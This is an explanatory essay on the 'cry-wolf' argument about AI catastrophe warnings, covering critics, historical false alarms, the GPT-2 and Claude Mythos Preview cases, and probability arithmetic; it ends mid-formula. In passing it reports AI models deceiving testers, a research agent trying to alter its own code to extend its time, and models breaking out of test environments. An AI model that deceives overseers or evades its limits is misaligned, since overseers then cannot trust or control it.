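# The cry-wolf argument against early and frequent warnings about AI risk

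## What is the cry-wolf argument about AI risk?

For more than a decade, some researchers have warned that future AI systems could escape human control and kill most or all of humanity, and the heads of several AI companies have recently done the same. The cry-wolf argument is that people who predict an AI catastrophe too early or too often lose their credibility, because the public and policymakers see nothing happen, stop believing the warnings, and do not listen when the danger is real. Both people who dismiss the danger and people who fear it make this argument.

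The argument is named after Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who shouts that a wolf is attacking the flock because he enjoys watching the villagers run to help. After he has tricked them several times, a wolf does come, and nobody answers his shouts. People who apply the fable to AI sometimes leave out that the boy was lying or that a wolf eventually came.

As a set of premises, the argument runs like this:

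1. People warn of an AI catastrophe before any AI system is able to cause one.
2. No catastrophe follows, at least for some years.
3. Listeners conclude that the warnings were wrong, and lower their trust in the people who gave them and in later warnings of the same kind.
4. A system that can cause a catastrophe arrives, people warn of it, and listeners ignore them.

The third premise is that a cry-wolf effect occurs, meaning that people respond less to a warning because no harm followed earlier ones. A false alarm here is any warning of harm that does not then occur, even if the warning was reasonable at the time, so careful people raise false alarms too.

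The full argument is for people who expect AI to threaten humanity eventually. For someone who thinks it never will, the fourth premise is irrelevant, and the first three support a different conclusion, that today's warnings deserve little belief. The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that early warnings do more harm to later ones than they do good in the meantime, for instance by getting researchers and regulators to start work.

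Crying wolf can refer to three different accusations. The first is deceit, where the warner knows there is no danger but raises the alarm for gain, as the boy in the fable did for fun. The second is bad timing, where the warner is sincere and perhaps right about the danger but speaks years before it exists. The third is repetition, where the warner is sincere and each warning may be defensible on its own, but there are so many that listeners stop telling them apart. It matters which accusation a critic is making, because proof that a researcher believes her own warning answers the charge of deceit but not the complaint that she spoke ten years too soon.

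### The argument among people who fear AI

In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, worried that the campaign to warn about AI risk had succeeded too soon. An open letter had just called for a pause in AI development, well-known scientists and executives had signed a statement on extinction risk, and political leaders were promising to look into the matter. Ó hÉigeartaigh could not rule out dangerous AI within ten years, but his own guess, for which he claimed no rigorous model, was closer to 15 to 40. In that case, the next few years would bring AI's benefits and nearer harms, but not extinction. He imagined that in 2028 the "2023 furore" would be starting to look silly, just as the world entered the period of greatest risk. Political leaders' support would matter most then, but they would remember how foolish people had looked the last time.

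Given this scenario, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised advocates to say plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive and that it may well take more than a decade. They should then explain that the subject cannot wait, because such AI might come sooner, choices made now have long consequences, and the work needs time. He told them not to gloat over winning a public debate that they might lose again within five years. He also warned them not to mistake a list of famous signatures for agreement among AI researchers, most of whom he thought still did not see a serious and imminent danger. He urged them to work with researchers on AI's present harms, who would probably appear to have been right, on shared aims such as outside testing and liability rules. He did not conclude that the early push was a mistake. He wrote that it might prove necessary even if the danger was decades off, but that it had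 a drawback its supporters should prepare for.

Commenters gave an answer that he called strong. If dangerous AI is 20 or 30 years away, one argued, AI in 2033 will still be doing impressive things and people will expect more to follow, so a warning from 2023 will not look foolish. Another added that even if research stalled, AI assistants and automation would touch too many lives for the subject to fade as nanotechnology had. A third expected much the same progress but replied that most people will see impressive systems that cause no large disaster as useful and harmless, and that the public will accuse the "doomers" of having slowed down something wonderful. The commenters disagree about whether a layperson who watches AI improve without catastrophe will conclude that it is powerful or that it is safe, though the same person could conclude both.

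Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario depends on years passing uneventfully. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a quicker mechanism in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They named it after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA language model was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise any alarm about AI, and does so too early. Everyone else correctly dismisses the alarm because the current technology does not justify it. When the technology later improves, the issue is hard to raise again because society has learned not to take it seriously.

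Science fiction led people to expect a bright red line, such as a machine saying that it has feelings, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that a "dull reddish-brown line" came first. Models that had learned to imitate human writing claimed early on to have feelings, for reasons that probably meant little, and companies and governments got used to ignoring such claims. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in other small incidents. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceived researchers who were testing them, and an automated research program from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time. People used to say that such events would be warning signs, but the world did nothing when they happened.

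In this version of the story, someone always has the lowest threshold for alarm, so everyone else's restraint cannot prevent the first premature warning, even though nobody misbehaves. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to act on ordinary warnings now, rather than wanting people to hold warnings back, because an unmistakable warning may never come or may come too late.

The evidence for the Lemoine effect, though, is one famous case and a handful of incidents, which is too little to support a law about "all alarms". The famous case is also less clear than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Anthropic's instructions to a 2025 Claude model, which treat the model's consciousness as an open question. They read the instructions as suppressing an awkward claim, but the instructions fall short of ridiculing it. Earlier, weaker incidents also didn't stop people from reacting in the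 summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the news caused a stir and that both companies paused some of their evaluations.

### The argument among critics of the warnings

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, gave the complaint about repetition its best-known wording in December 2024, while moderating DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), a panel of AI specialists and investors. He said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because people were starting to discount their predictions as "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was describing how listeners reacted, and his remark leaves open whether they were right. On the same panel, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo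 said that people had once taken everything from trains to electricity for the end of the world. Her comparison fits the fable less well, because the boy lost credibility through his own false alarms, while the researchers who fear AI are not the people who feared railways.

Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year's AI debate, went beyond Roose and claimed that the alarm of 2023 had already backfired. It cited the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047, a failed California bill on the largest AI models, as cautionary tales. But a backlash against regulation is weaker evidence for the cry-wolf argument than a loss of trust, because a legislator can believe a warning and still reject the bill that comes with it.

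In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay on X that drew 42 million views within days. He compared the moment to the weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic and told readers that AI could already do much of his job and would soon do theirs. Mashable responded with an opinion piece, which a technology blog reposted under the name Creative Collaboration as *The AI industry has a big Chicken Little problem* (2026). The writer had heard such warnings "over, and over, and over", and found it hard to believe a weather report from Chicken Little. Unlike Aesop's boy, who lies about the wolf, the folk-tale hen sincerely believes that the sky is falling. The writer also conceded that some of the predictions would surely come true in the long run, which comes close to admitting that the threat is real.

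Shumer's essay was about work. TheWrap's *The AI Jobs Apocalypse Isn’t Here Yet, But the Panic Is Real* treated it as another episode in the fear of mass unemployment and barely mentioned extinction. If readers group all dire statements about AI together, as the Mashable writer did, a wrong forecast about jobs can lead some of them to stop listening to a biosecurity expert, even if no one person has warned repeatedly.

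In a June 2026 post, tiny corp, a small company that makes AI computers and software, stated the fourth premise: if AI ever is dangerous, nobody will listen.

Three months later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill all of humanity before the decade is over. Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In his post, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill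 all humans*, Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Other insiders agreed. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. But it also cites a Pentagon official who dismissed the whole thing as a doom loop.

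Hubinger's claim was narrower than what many people heard. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the current risk low and that his estimate concerned future AI without proper safeguards. As people repeated the number, they dropped this condition. Coxon's statement lost its "could" in a similar way, and Marcus's headline rebuts a flat prediction of extinction by 2030. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, many people will remember the date, but few will remember that Coxon said "could".

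Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, uses the episode to argue for discounting such warnings. He grants that the people making them may be sincere and well-intentioned. But he compares a new warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with Amodei's earlier alarms about the text generator GPT-2 and about unemployment of 20%. The new warning is that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Sharp recommends treating the frontier AI community as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong", which turns the third premise into advice to the reader. He also calls the fears vague and unfalsifiable, which conflicts with his claim that the warnings are often wrong, because a prediction that no one can test cannot have a record of failure.

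*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, makes the version of the argument closest to the fable. Jones accuses the industry of "criti-hype", self-criticism so exaggerated that it works as promotion, and says that citizens no longer know what to believe. Yet he thinks that rogue AI which builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure is a serious risk, and he objects to the apocalyptic talk because it "dilutes the substance" of that risk. In his account, as in the fable, those raising the alarm are dishonest and the danger is real, but he gives no evidence that the public has stopped listening. His one figure on public opinion, 89% support for regulation, hardly suggests that it has.

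Two other critics of Coxon made nearly the opposite complaint, that audiences have given such warnings too much credit. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, points out that the claims are nothing new, citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's repeated warnings, and asks why Coxon's posts made such an impact. He suggests that they may have been a final straw amid growing unease about AI, and he faults journalists for questioning the claims too little. Marcus argues that a decade of doom talk has made the AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time. If they are right, at least ten years of repetition had not produced the cry-wolf effect among journalists and investors by September 2026. View counts on X are a poor measure of trust, though, and people can share a post to mock it.

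### The charge that warnings are a sales pitch

Some critics make a separate charge, that the warnings are advertising. The Mashable writer told readers to take an AI entrepreneur's talk of world-changing technology as a sales pitch. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the version that is hardest to refute. It argues that companies that have to justify enormous investments gain from the belief that their product could end civilisation, whether or not anyone intends it and even if the risk is real. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The company leaders also had the same fears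 before they had companies, and Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander adds that a corporate plot would be incredibly dumb. Constantin reports Coxon's statement that he left two months before his equity would have vested, which also counts against a financial motive. Together these points are strong evidence against deliberate deceit. They don't answer Serazio's version, in which an honest warning still sells the product, and they don't show whether the warnings came too early, since people can voice even a sincere, long-held fear too soon.

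## Have past warnings about AI been false alarms?

Whether the warnings came too early depends partly on what people warned of. Critics tend to cite the same few cases: a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019, two open statements from 2023, some proposals to regulate AI models by size and, since April 2026, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Claude Mythos Preview model. Most of these warnings were narrower than people generally believe, though some were still false alarms.

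### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The announcement doesn't mention extinction or contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people still attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI gave no date or probability for the harms it feared. It called withholding the model an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure this was the right decision, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

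OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that by August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already out and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text as barely more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

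As far as anyone could tell after nine months, the alarm about GPT-2 itself was false. OpenAI's more general claim, that language models were making fake content easier to produce, has held up better. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who described how his project used to receive "AI slop", machine-written security reports that were obviously wrong.

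In 2019 EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that hinting at dangers without evidence carries risks of its own. That criticism still seems fair, because OpenAI listed possible abuses of GPT-2 but published no measurement of how much the model would help anyone commit them.

### The open statements of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter said that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. It gave no date or probability, and came closest to a forecast when it mentioned economic and political disruptions "that AI will cause". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter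 Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explained that the letter did not ask anyone to withdraw systems already on the market. It also conceded that the organisers might be wrong to expect human-level AI soon.

No pause followed, and The Decoder later wrote that the letter had made headlines but had no impact on the industry's pace. Companies trained systems more powerful than GPT-4, and civilisation survived. The signatories had not predicted otherwise. Still, people rarely ask for an emergency halt unless they think the next systems might be dangerous, and the signatories wrote that the time for limits was "now". Their warning was precautionary, meaning that it treated a harm as possible and bad enough to guard against without claiming that it was likely. The worst harms they raised did not occur with the models that came straight after GPT-4, so the letter was a false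 alarm about those models, though possibly a reasonable one.

The other statement, from May 2023, is harder to judge. More than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributed the risk to "advanced, future AI systems", and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the conversations nuclear scientists had before anyone had built an atomic bomb. The signatories set no deadline and proposed no particular law, so the statement cannot have become a false alarm by 2026. A critic has to argue instead that the risk was negligible from the start, and hardly any event short of extinction could settle who was right.

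Some people were already tired of warnings. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day the statement came out, called it "yet another warning". She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who questioned the signatories' motives rather than their track record, accusing "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias.

### A search for failed predictions

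In January 2025 Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who herself fears AI catastrophe, looked for a specific prediction about AI catastrophe that events had since refuted. She started with five public accusations of crying wolf, including a remark by Roose and an opinion piece in Forbes, and found that none cited such a prediction. She then asked Twitter users to send her one, but nobody sent anything that met her standard, which she admitted was high.

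She acknowledged that fewer than 10,000 people saw her request and that her followers mostly shared her side of the debate. Proving that no failed prediction exists would take an audit of everything AI safety advocates have ever said. She thought her own obsessive reading came close to such an audit, but she could not prove it. Her search is weak evidence that there are no failed predictions, but better evidence that people who make the accusation seldom have an example ready.

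People instead sent Hastings-Woodhouse mostly calls for regulation, which she argued are a different thing. Someone who wants the government to regulate AI above a certain level may believe only that there is a small chance of a very large harm, and that the burden of caution is small by comparison. She applied the same reasoning to the pause letter. A commenter on her essay recalled that most of the proposals critics mock would have set rules on matters such as liability and would not have banned anything.

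Hastings-Woodhouse's definition of crying wolf leaves out much of what annoys people, though. Another commenter, one of the researchers behind an experiment on deceptive behaviour in a language model, complained about a popular Twitter account that posts alarming memes about AI. He said one of its tweets had implied that his team caught the model trying to escape in the real world, when the team had set up the situation as a test. Others thought the tweet was a fair summary. Hastings-Woodhouse agreed that the account sensationalises, but said it was not crying wolf as she had defined it. She then wondered whether her definition was "too pedantic" and missed the spirit of the complaint. It probably does miss it, because listeners can lose trust in people who exaggerate every new result, even if those people never name a date.

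Hastings-Woodhouse had a similar difficulty with Yudkowsky, who draws many of the accusations of crying wolf. He holds that an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence at almost any time, and he refuses to predict when. She thought this could be seen as either creditable or a cop-out, and accepted that people have every right to be suspicious when those predicting a disaster can postpone it indefinitely. She set a deadline of ten years at most, or early 2035, for her own side, the AI safety community. If AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged by then, she thinks it will be fair to say that the community cried wolf.

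### Compute thresholds

In her view, the proposals that most damaged her side's credibility were those that set their limits too low. They measure a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts.

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed three tiers of rules for the European Union's AI Act in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). The strictest tier covered the most general models, which about ten providers then offered. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, this tier began at 10^23 operations, and the organisation described the models in it as a potential existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers who could not prove a model "absolutely trustworthy" would have had to stop work on it or even withdraw it. Meta's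 Llama 2-70B, which anyone could download, had already passed the 10^23 threshold. At least 324 models had probably passed it by May 2025, by the count in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

Hastings-Woodhouse called the threshold a mistake that contributed to the cry-wolf effect, but denied that it was a refuted prediction. Her distinction is right, but it supports her argument less here than elsewhere, because a rule that classes existing models as possible existential risks is a warning about those models. Hundreds of models in that category have since been released and replaced without a catastrophe. To its credit, The Future Society presented compute as a stand-in that regulators should update until they had something better.

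One person who answered Hastings-Woodhouse's request for examples of crying wolf said that Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, had once claimed that every model above 10^23 operations risked causing sudden extinction, and had demanded that companies delete them all. The group had supposedly removed this from its website. Hastings-Woodhouse could not confirm the story but would not have been surprised if it were true, and she considered it the most straightforward example she received. She asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

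An undated proposal by Stop AI has a higher starting threshold and an even more drastic plan. The group wants governments to destroy every model above 10^25 operations, about the level of GPT-4, and later to lower the cap to 10^12. It compares the lower cap to IBM's Watson, which ran at 80 trillion operations per second, but the cap limits total operations, not speed. Watson would have reached it in about an eightieth of a second. The group concedes that it may be wrong to expect human-level AI in the next year or two, but says that would be fine because only the opposite error, expecting it too late, is irreversible.

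SB 1047, the failed California bill, does not belong in lists of false alarms, though it often appears in them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and to expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down, follow a written safety plan and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. The bill targeted disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Legislators found that "future development" in AI "may" make these possible.

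An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That was accurate, since the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The bill amounted to a conditional warning, one that names the condition under which people should expect the harm, and no known model had met that condition when Newsom vetoed it.

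Thresholds of this kind go out of date. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a threshold that once covered only hypothetical models will soon cover many ordinary ones. The bill allowed for this by letting a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027.

### Trains and electricity

Hastings-Woodhouse also checked Sarah Guo's comparison with trains and electricity, and could not find anyone who had expected either to end the world. Victorian doctors did speculate that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain, and newspapers spread stories of "railway madness". New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several deaths, including that of a lineman electrocuted in public view in 1889. These were fears of local harm, and the fear of the wires was sensible.

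Hastings-Woodhouse did find apocalyptic fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists unanimously disagreed with him, and CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, published its reasons for calling it safe. When Hastings-Woodhouse first worried about AI, she hoped to find similar reassurance from experts, but she found that many of the leading experts were worried too.

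Her historical research was mostly web searches and a long exchange with an AI model, so it could have missed something. Still, it is enough to shift the burden of proof to anyone who repeats Guo's claim. A weaker version of Guo's point holds, because credible doctors believed in railway madness and were wrong. That is a reason to examine expert alarm about AI carefully, but it is little evidence of whether the alarm is mistaken.

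### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to organisations that would use it to find and repair security flaws. The Decoder compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, and in both cases the company's stated fear was misuse. This time, however, the company published evidence, reporting that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In FFmpeg, a widely used media library, it found a flaw in a line of code that an automated testing tool had hit five million times without detecting the problem. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

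People outside the company had noticed a change in AI tools generally. Kroah-Hartman said that the worthless security reports had suddenly given way to real ones. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted in this case.

About two months later Anthropic put a version with extra safeguards on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took this as proof that the alarm had been for show. He wrote that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply in the meantime. He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, and he accused them of repeating a strategy of "scare, hype, release" for seven years.

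Marcus is right about the names, and Anthropic plainly benefited from the attention. But Anthropic had said in April that it planned to develop safeguards, try them on a less risky model and then make Mythos-class models broadly available, although two months is a short time to do that. His remark that the world has not ended also doesn't address Anthropic's reason for withholding the model, which was the risk of cyberattacks.

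Later tests support the claims about capability. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended practice network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. By December, two newer OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test conditions made this easier, since the testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

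The evidence on harm is more mixed. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of a surge in recorded software flaws to AI. The count passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, perhaps from 700 to 1,400. These figures do not show how much damage the attacks did or how many of them involved AI. They suggest a worsening problem that is still well short of a catastrophe. The comparison with GPT-2 fails on the most important point, because Mythos Preview could do the dangerous thing its makers described.

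### Warnings that are still open

The deadlines for some warnings have not yet passed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, predicted that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Hastings-Woodhouse concluded that nobody can fairly accuse him of crying wolf before 2043. That is generous, since people will seldom still remember a 20-year forecast by the time it can be proved wrong. Hinton's forecast was also about AI's capability, so it could come true even if the AI does none of the harm he fears.

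The same applies to the forecasts in Stop AI's proposal. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than all humans in five years. Neither statement predicts a disaster, although Stop AI uses both to argue that one is near.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, came closer to a testable warning of catastrophe. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He named the event and a period that ends in November 2029, but unlike Hubinger, he gave no figure for the risk. If 2029 passes without a takeover, people who took "high" to mean 30% and people who took it to mean 90% will disagree about how wrong he was.

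## Does a warning lose its worth when nothing happens?

The headline of BusinessGreen's *The real message from the parable of the boy who cried wolf* replies to the cry-wolf argument by ending with the words "is that there was a wolf". On this reading, the villagers made a mistake too. Once they knew the boy was a liar, they could learn nothing about wolves from his shouts. But they had known before he ever shouted that wolves eat sheep, and his lies didn't change that. They stayed at home as if his unreliability meant the flock was safe, when they should have gone back to their earlier view of the danger and found a better lookout.

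The Laboratorium's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2022) retells the fable in the villagers' voice and puts more of the blame on them. Each of the first three times the boy shouts, they have a new reason to call him a liar: there are no wolves around here, the wolves are scared of people, the wolves are friendly. By the second shout they can see the wolf. They ignore the fourth shout, the wolf eats the boy, and they agree it was his fault. Listeners who keep changing what counts as a wolf can dismiss a true alarm as false.

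In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander admits to making the same mistake as the villagers in the fable. In 2024 he dismissed claims that Joe Biden had dementia because Republicans had said the same in 2020 and 2022, and Biden had then performed well in public. Alexander still thinks Republicans would have made the accusation whether or not it was true. But he estimates that a man of Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year. Alexander hadn't been paying attention for two years, so there was roughly an 8% chance that Biden had developed it without his noticing, and the accusers' poor record did not reduce that chance.

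The reply that the wolf did come in the end shows only that past false alarms don't make anyone safe. The villagers still lost their flock because they had stopped believing the boy, so an honest lookout who can foresee that reaction has reason to care about his own record of false alarms. The reply also assumes that there is a wolf, which is what someone who doubts that AI will ever threaten humanity disputes.

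### How much trust should a false alarm cost?

An honest lookout shouts only when he thinks he has seen something, so when no wolf comes, the villagers should trust his eyesight a little less. How much less depends on how sure he said he was.

Alexander starts with a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. She advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. He takes it and is fine. She gives the same advice about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and he is fine both times. He calls her a fraud who has been wrong three times, then takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that when something has to happen eventually, saying "maybe this will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction.

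His arithmetic uses Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards the theory under which what happened was more likely. His example is the fear that sending Ukraine new weapons would lead Vladimir Putin to use a nuclear weapon. A listener starts with 50% belief in a risky theory, in which each new weapon has a 2% chance of causing this, and 50% in a safe theory, in which there is no chance. Three deliveries then pass safely. The probability of this was 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, under the risky theory and 100% under the safe one. After these three false alarms, belief in the risky theory has fallen from 50% to 0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 1), or 48.5%.

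A confident warner loses trust much faster. Alexander imagines Penny Panic, who says before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. If she puts the chance at 90% and three Republican terms pass without a dictatorship, the probability of that outcome under her theory is only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A listener who gave her theory even odds at the start should now give it about a 0.1% chance.

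The same calculation applies to AI warnings whose deadlines haven't passed. Suppose a listener thinks Evan Hubinger's figure, taken as a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, is as likely to be right as a figure of zero. A safe decade should lower belief in Hubinger's figure only from 50% to about 47%. Starting from the same 50%, three safe years should lower belief in Paul Christiano's "high risk" of a takeover within three years to 41% if "high risk" means 30%, or to 9% if it means 90%.

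Alexander's lesson slightly overstates what his arithmetic supports, because every safe step is some evidence against the warning. After 35 safe steps, belief in the 2% theory has fallen to a third, and after 109 it is below 10%. Someone who keeps giving the same low-probability warning eventually deserves to lose the argument, but only after far more false alarms than the three or four that critics of AI warnings usually cite.

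### Does the danger grow?

Alexander defends repeated warnings by distinguishing risks that grow from risks that stay constant. An old man is more likely to die each year, and a drug is more likely to kill at each higher dose. But Alexander sees no reason why the chance of Penny's coup should grow from one election to the next. If a constant risk doesn't lead to harm, people should return to their original estimate and trust the alarmist less. They learn very little when the early stages of a growing risk pass safely, because those stages were never likely to be fatal. Alexander considers AI a growing risk.

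People who warn of a rising hazard can still be embarrassed when nothing happens. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a living 150-year-old would be strong evidence of immortality, though a living 90-year-old is almost none. One of them proposed a thought experiment in which an assistant tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, hides a ball at random in one of 100 closed boxes. Someone else then opens the boxes one at a time. At the start, there is a 50% chance that a ball was hidden and a 0.5% chance that it is in the next box. After 90 empty boxes, the chance that a ball was hidden has fallen to 9%, but the chance that it is in the next box has risen to 0.9%. In the same way, a reasonable person could grow more doubtful each year that AI will ever cause a catastrophe and also more worried about the next model.

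Sceptical commenters objected that Alexander assumes what he needs to prove. Everyone agrees that old men die and that any drug is toxic at some dose, but the two sides disagree about whether AI becomes catastrophic at some level of capability. Alexander supports the assumption by arguing that it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists.

Claude Mythos Preview and its successors proved Alexander right about hacking in 2026, so it no longer makes sense to say that AI poses zero danger however capable it becomes. But a system that breaks into networks is still a long way from one that ends humanity, and the tests provide little evidence of how steeply that larger risk rises, if it does. One commenter argued that it need not rise much, because many people with slightly weaker AIs could stop one person with a stronger one. Another replied that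 this works only if the weaker AIs are trustworthy and their owners, who include rival companies and countries at war, cooperate. The sceptics have a point here, because Alexander's arithmetic shows how to revise a belief about AI risk but doesn't provide the starting belief.

### How many false alarms is a real one worth?

Even a small risk can justify a warning if the harm is large enough. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argues that if losing the flock is 100 times as bad as answering an alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth tolerating to prevent one attack. With 99 false alarms and one real one, answering them all is exactly as bad as losing the flock.

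Meteorologists have long used this reasoning. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to the fable using modern prices. Responding to a warning costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, and losing three sheep at $200 each costs $600. The cost of responding is a tenth of the loss, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false alarms without any mistake on his part or the villagers', but the villagers stopped responding at a false-alarm ratio of about 67%.

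Grace therefore objects to the assumption that a person gets only one chance to raise an alarm. She suspects that this assumption frightens people who see real risks from AI into silence, and there is good evidence of such a fear. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. AI researchers and local policymakers showed the same reluctance, which was stronger when people would be the only one speaking up.

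Grace does not want to excuse every alarmist, since anyone can say afterwards that the risk was only small. She suggests collecting and scoring a person's or movement's predictions. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If nothing happens, a 2% warning adds 0.0004 to its author's score and a 90% warning adds 0.81. Nobody could score a correct prediction of extinction, so the record would have to consist of forecasts about nearer and smaller events, such as cyberattacks or what the next models can do.

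A commenter on Grace's essay objected that her calculation overlooks how the risk of a false alarm may be more worthwhile to the shepherd who raises it than to the neighbours who answer. If a missed wolf is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for him but only 10 times as bad for them, then after twenty false alarms he will still think it worth raising another, but they will have stopped coming. The objection applies only partly to AI. Extinction would kill the listeners too, so they have as much to lose as anyone. But a pause in AI development would cost investors and employees far more than it would cost a campaigner, and listeners who think the danger unlikely will tolerate fewer alarms.

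A simple model can combine these points. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of anything. A warning is worth giving if

pRL > C + (1 − p)dRV

Here p is the chance that the harm happens now, R is the share of people who respond, L is the loss they could avert, and C is the cost of the alarm. In the last term, which represents the damage to later warnings, d is the fraction by which response falls after a false alarm and V is the loss that later warnings could avert.

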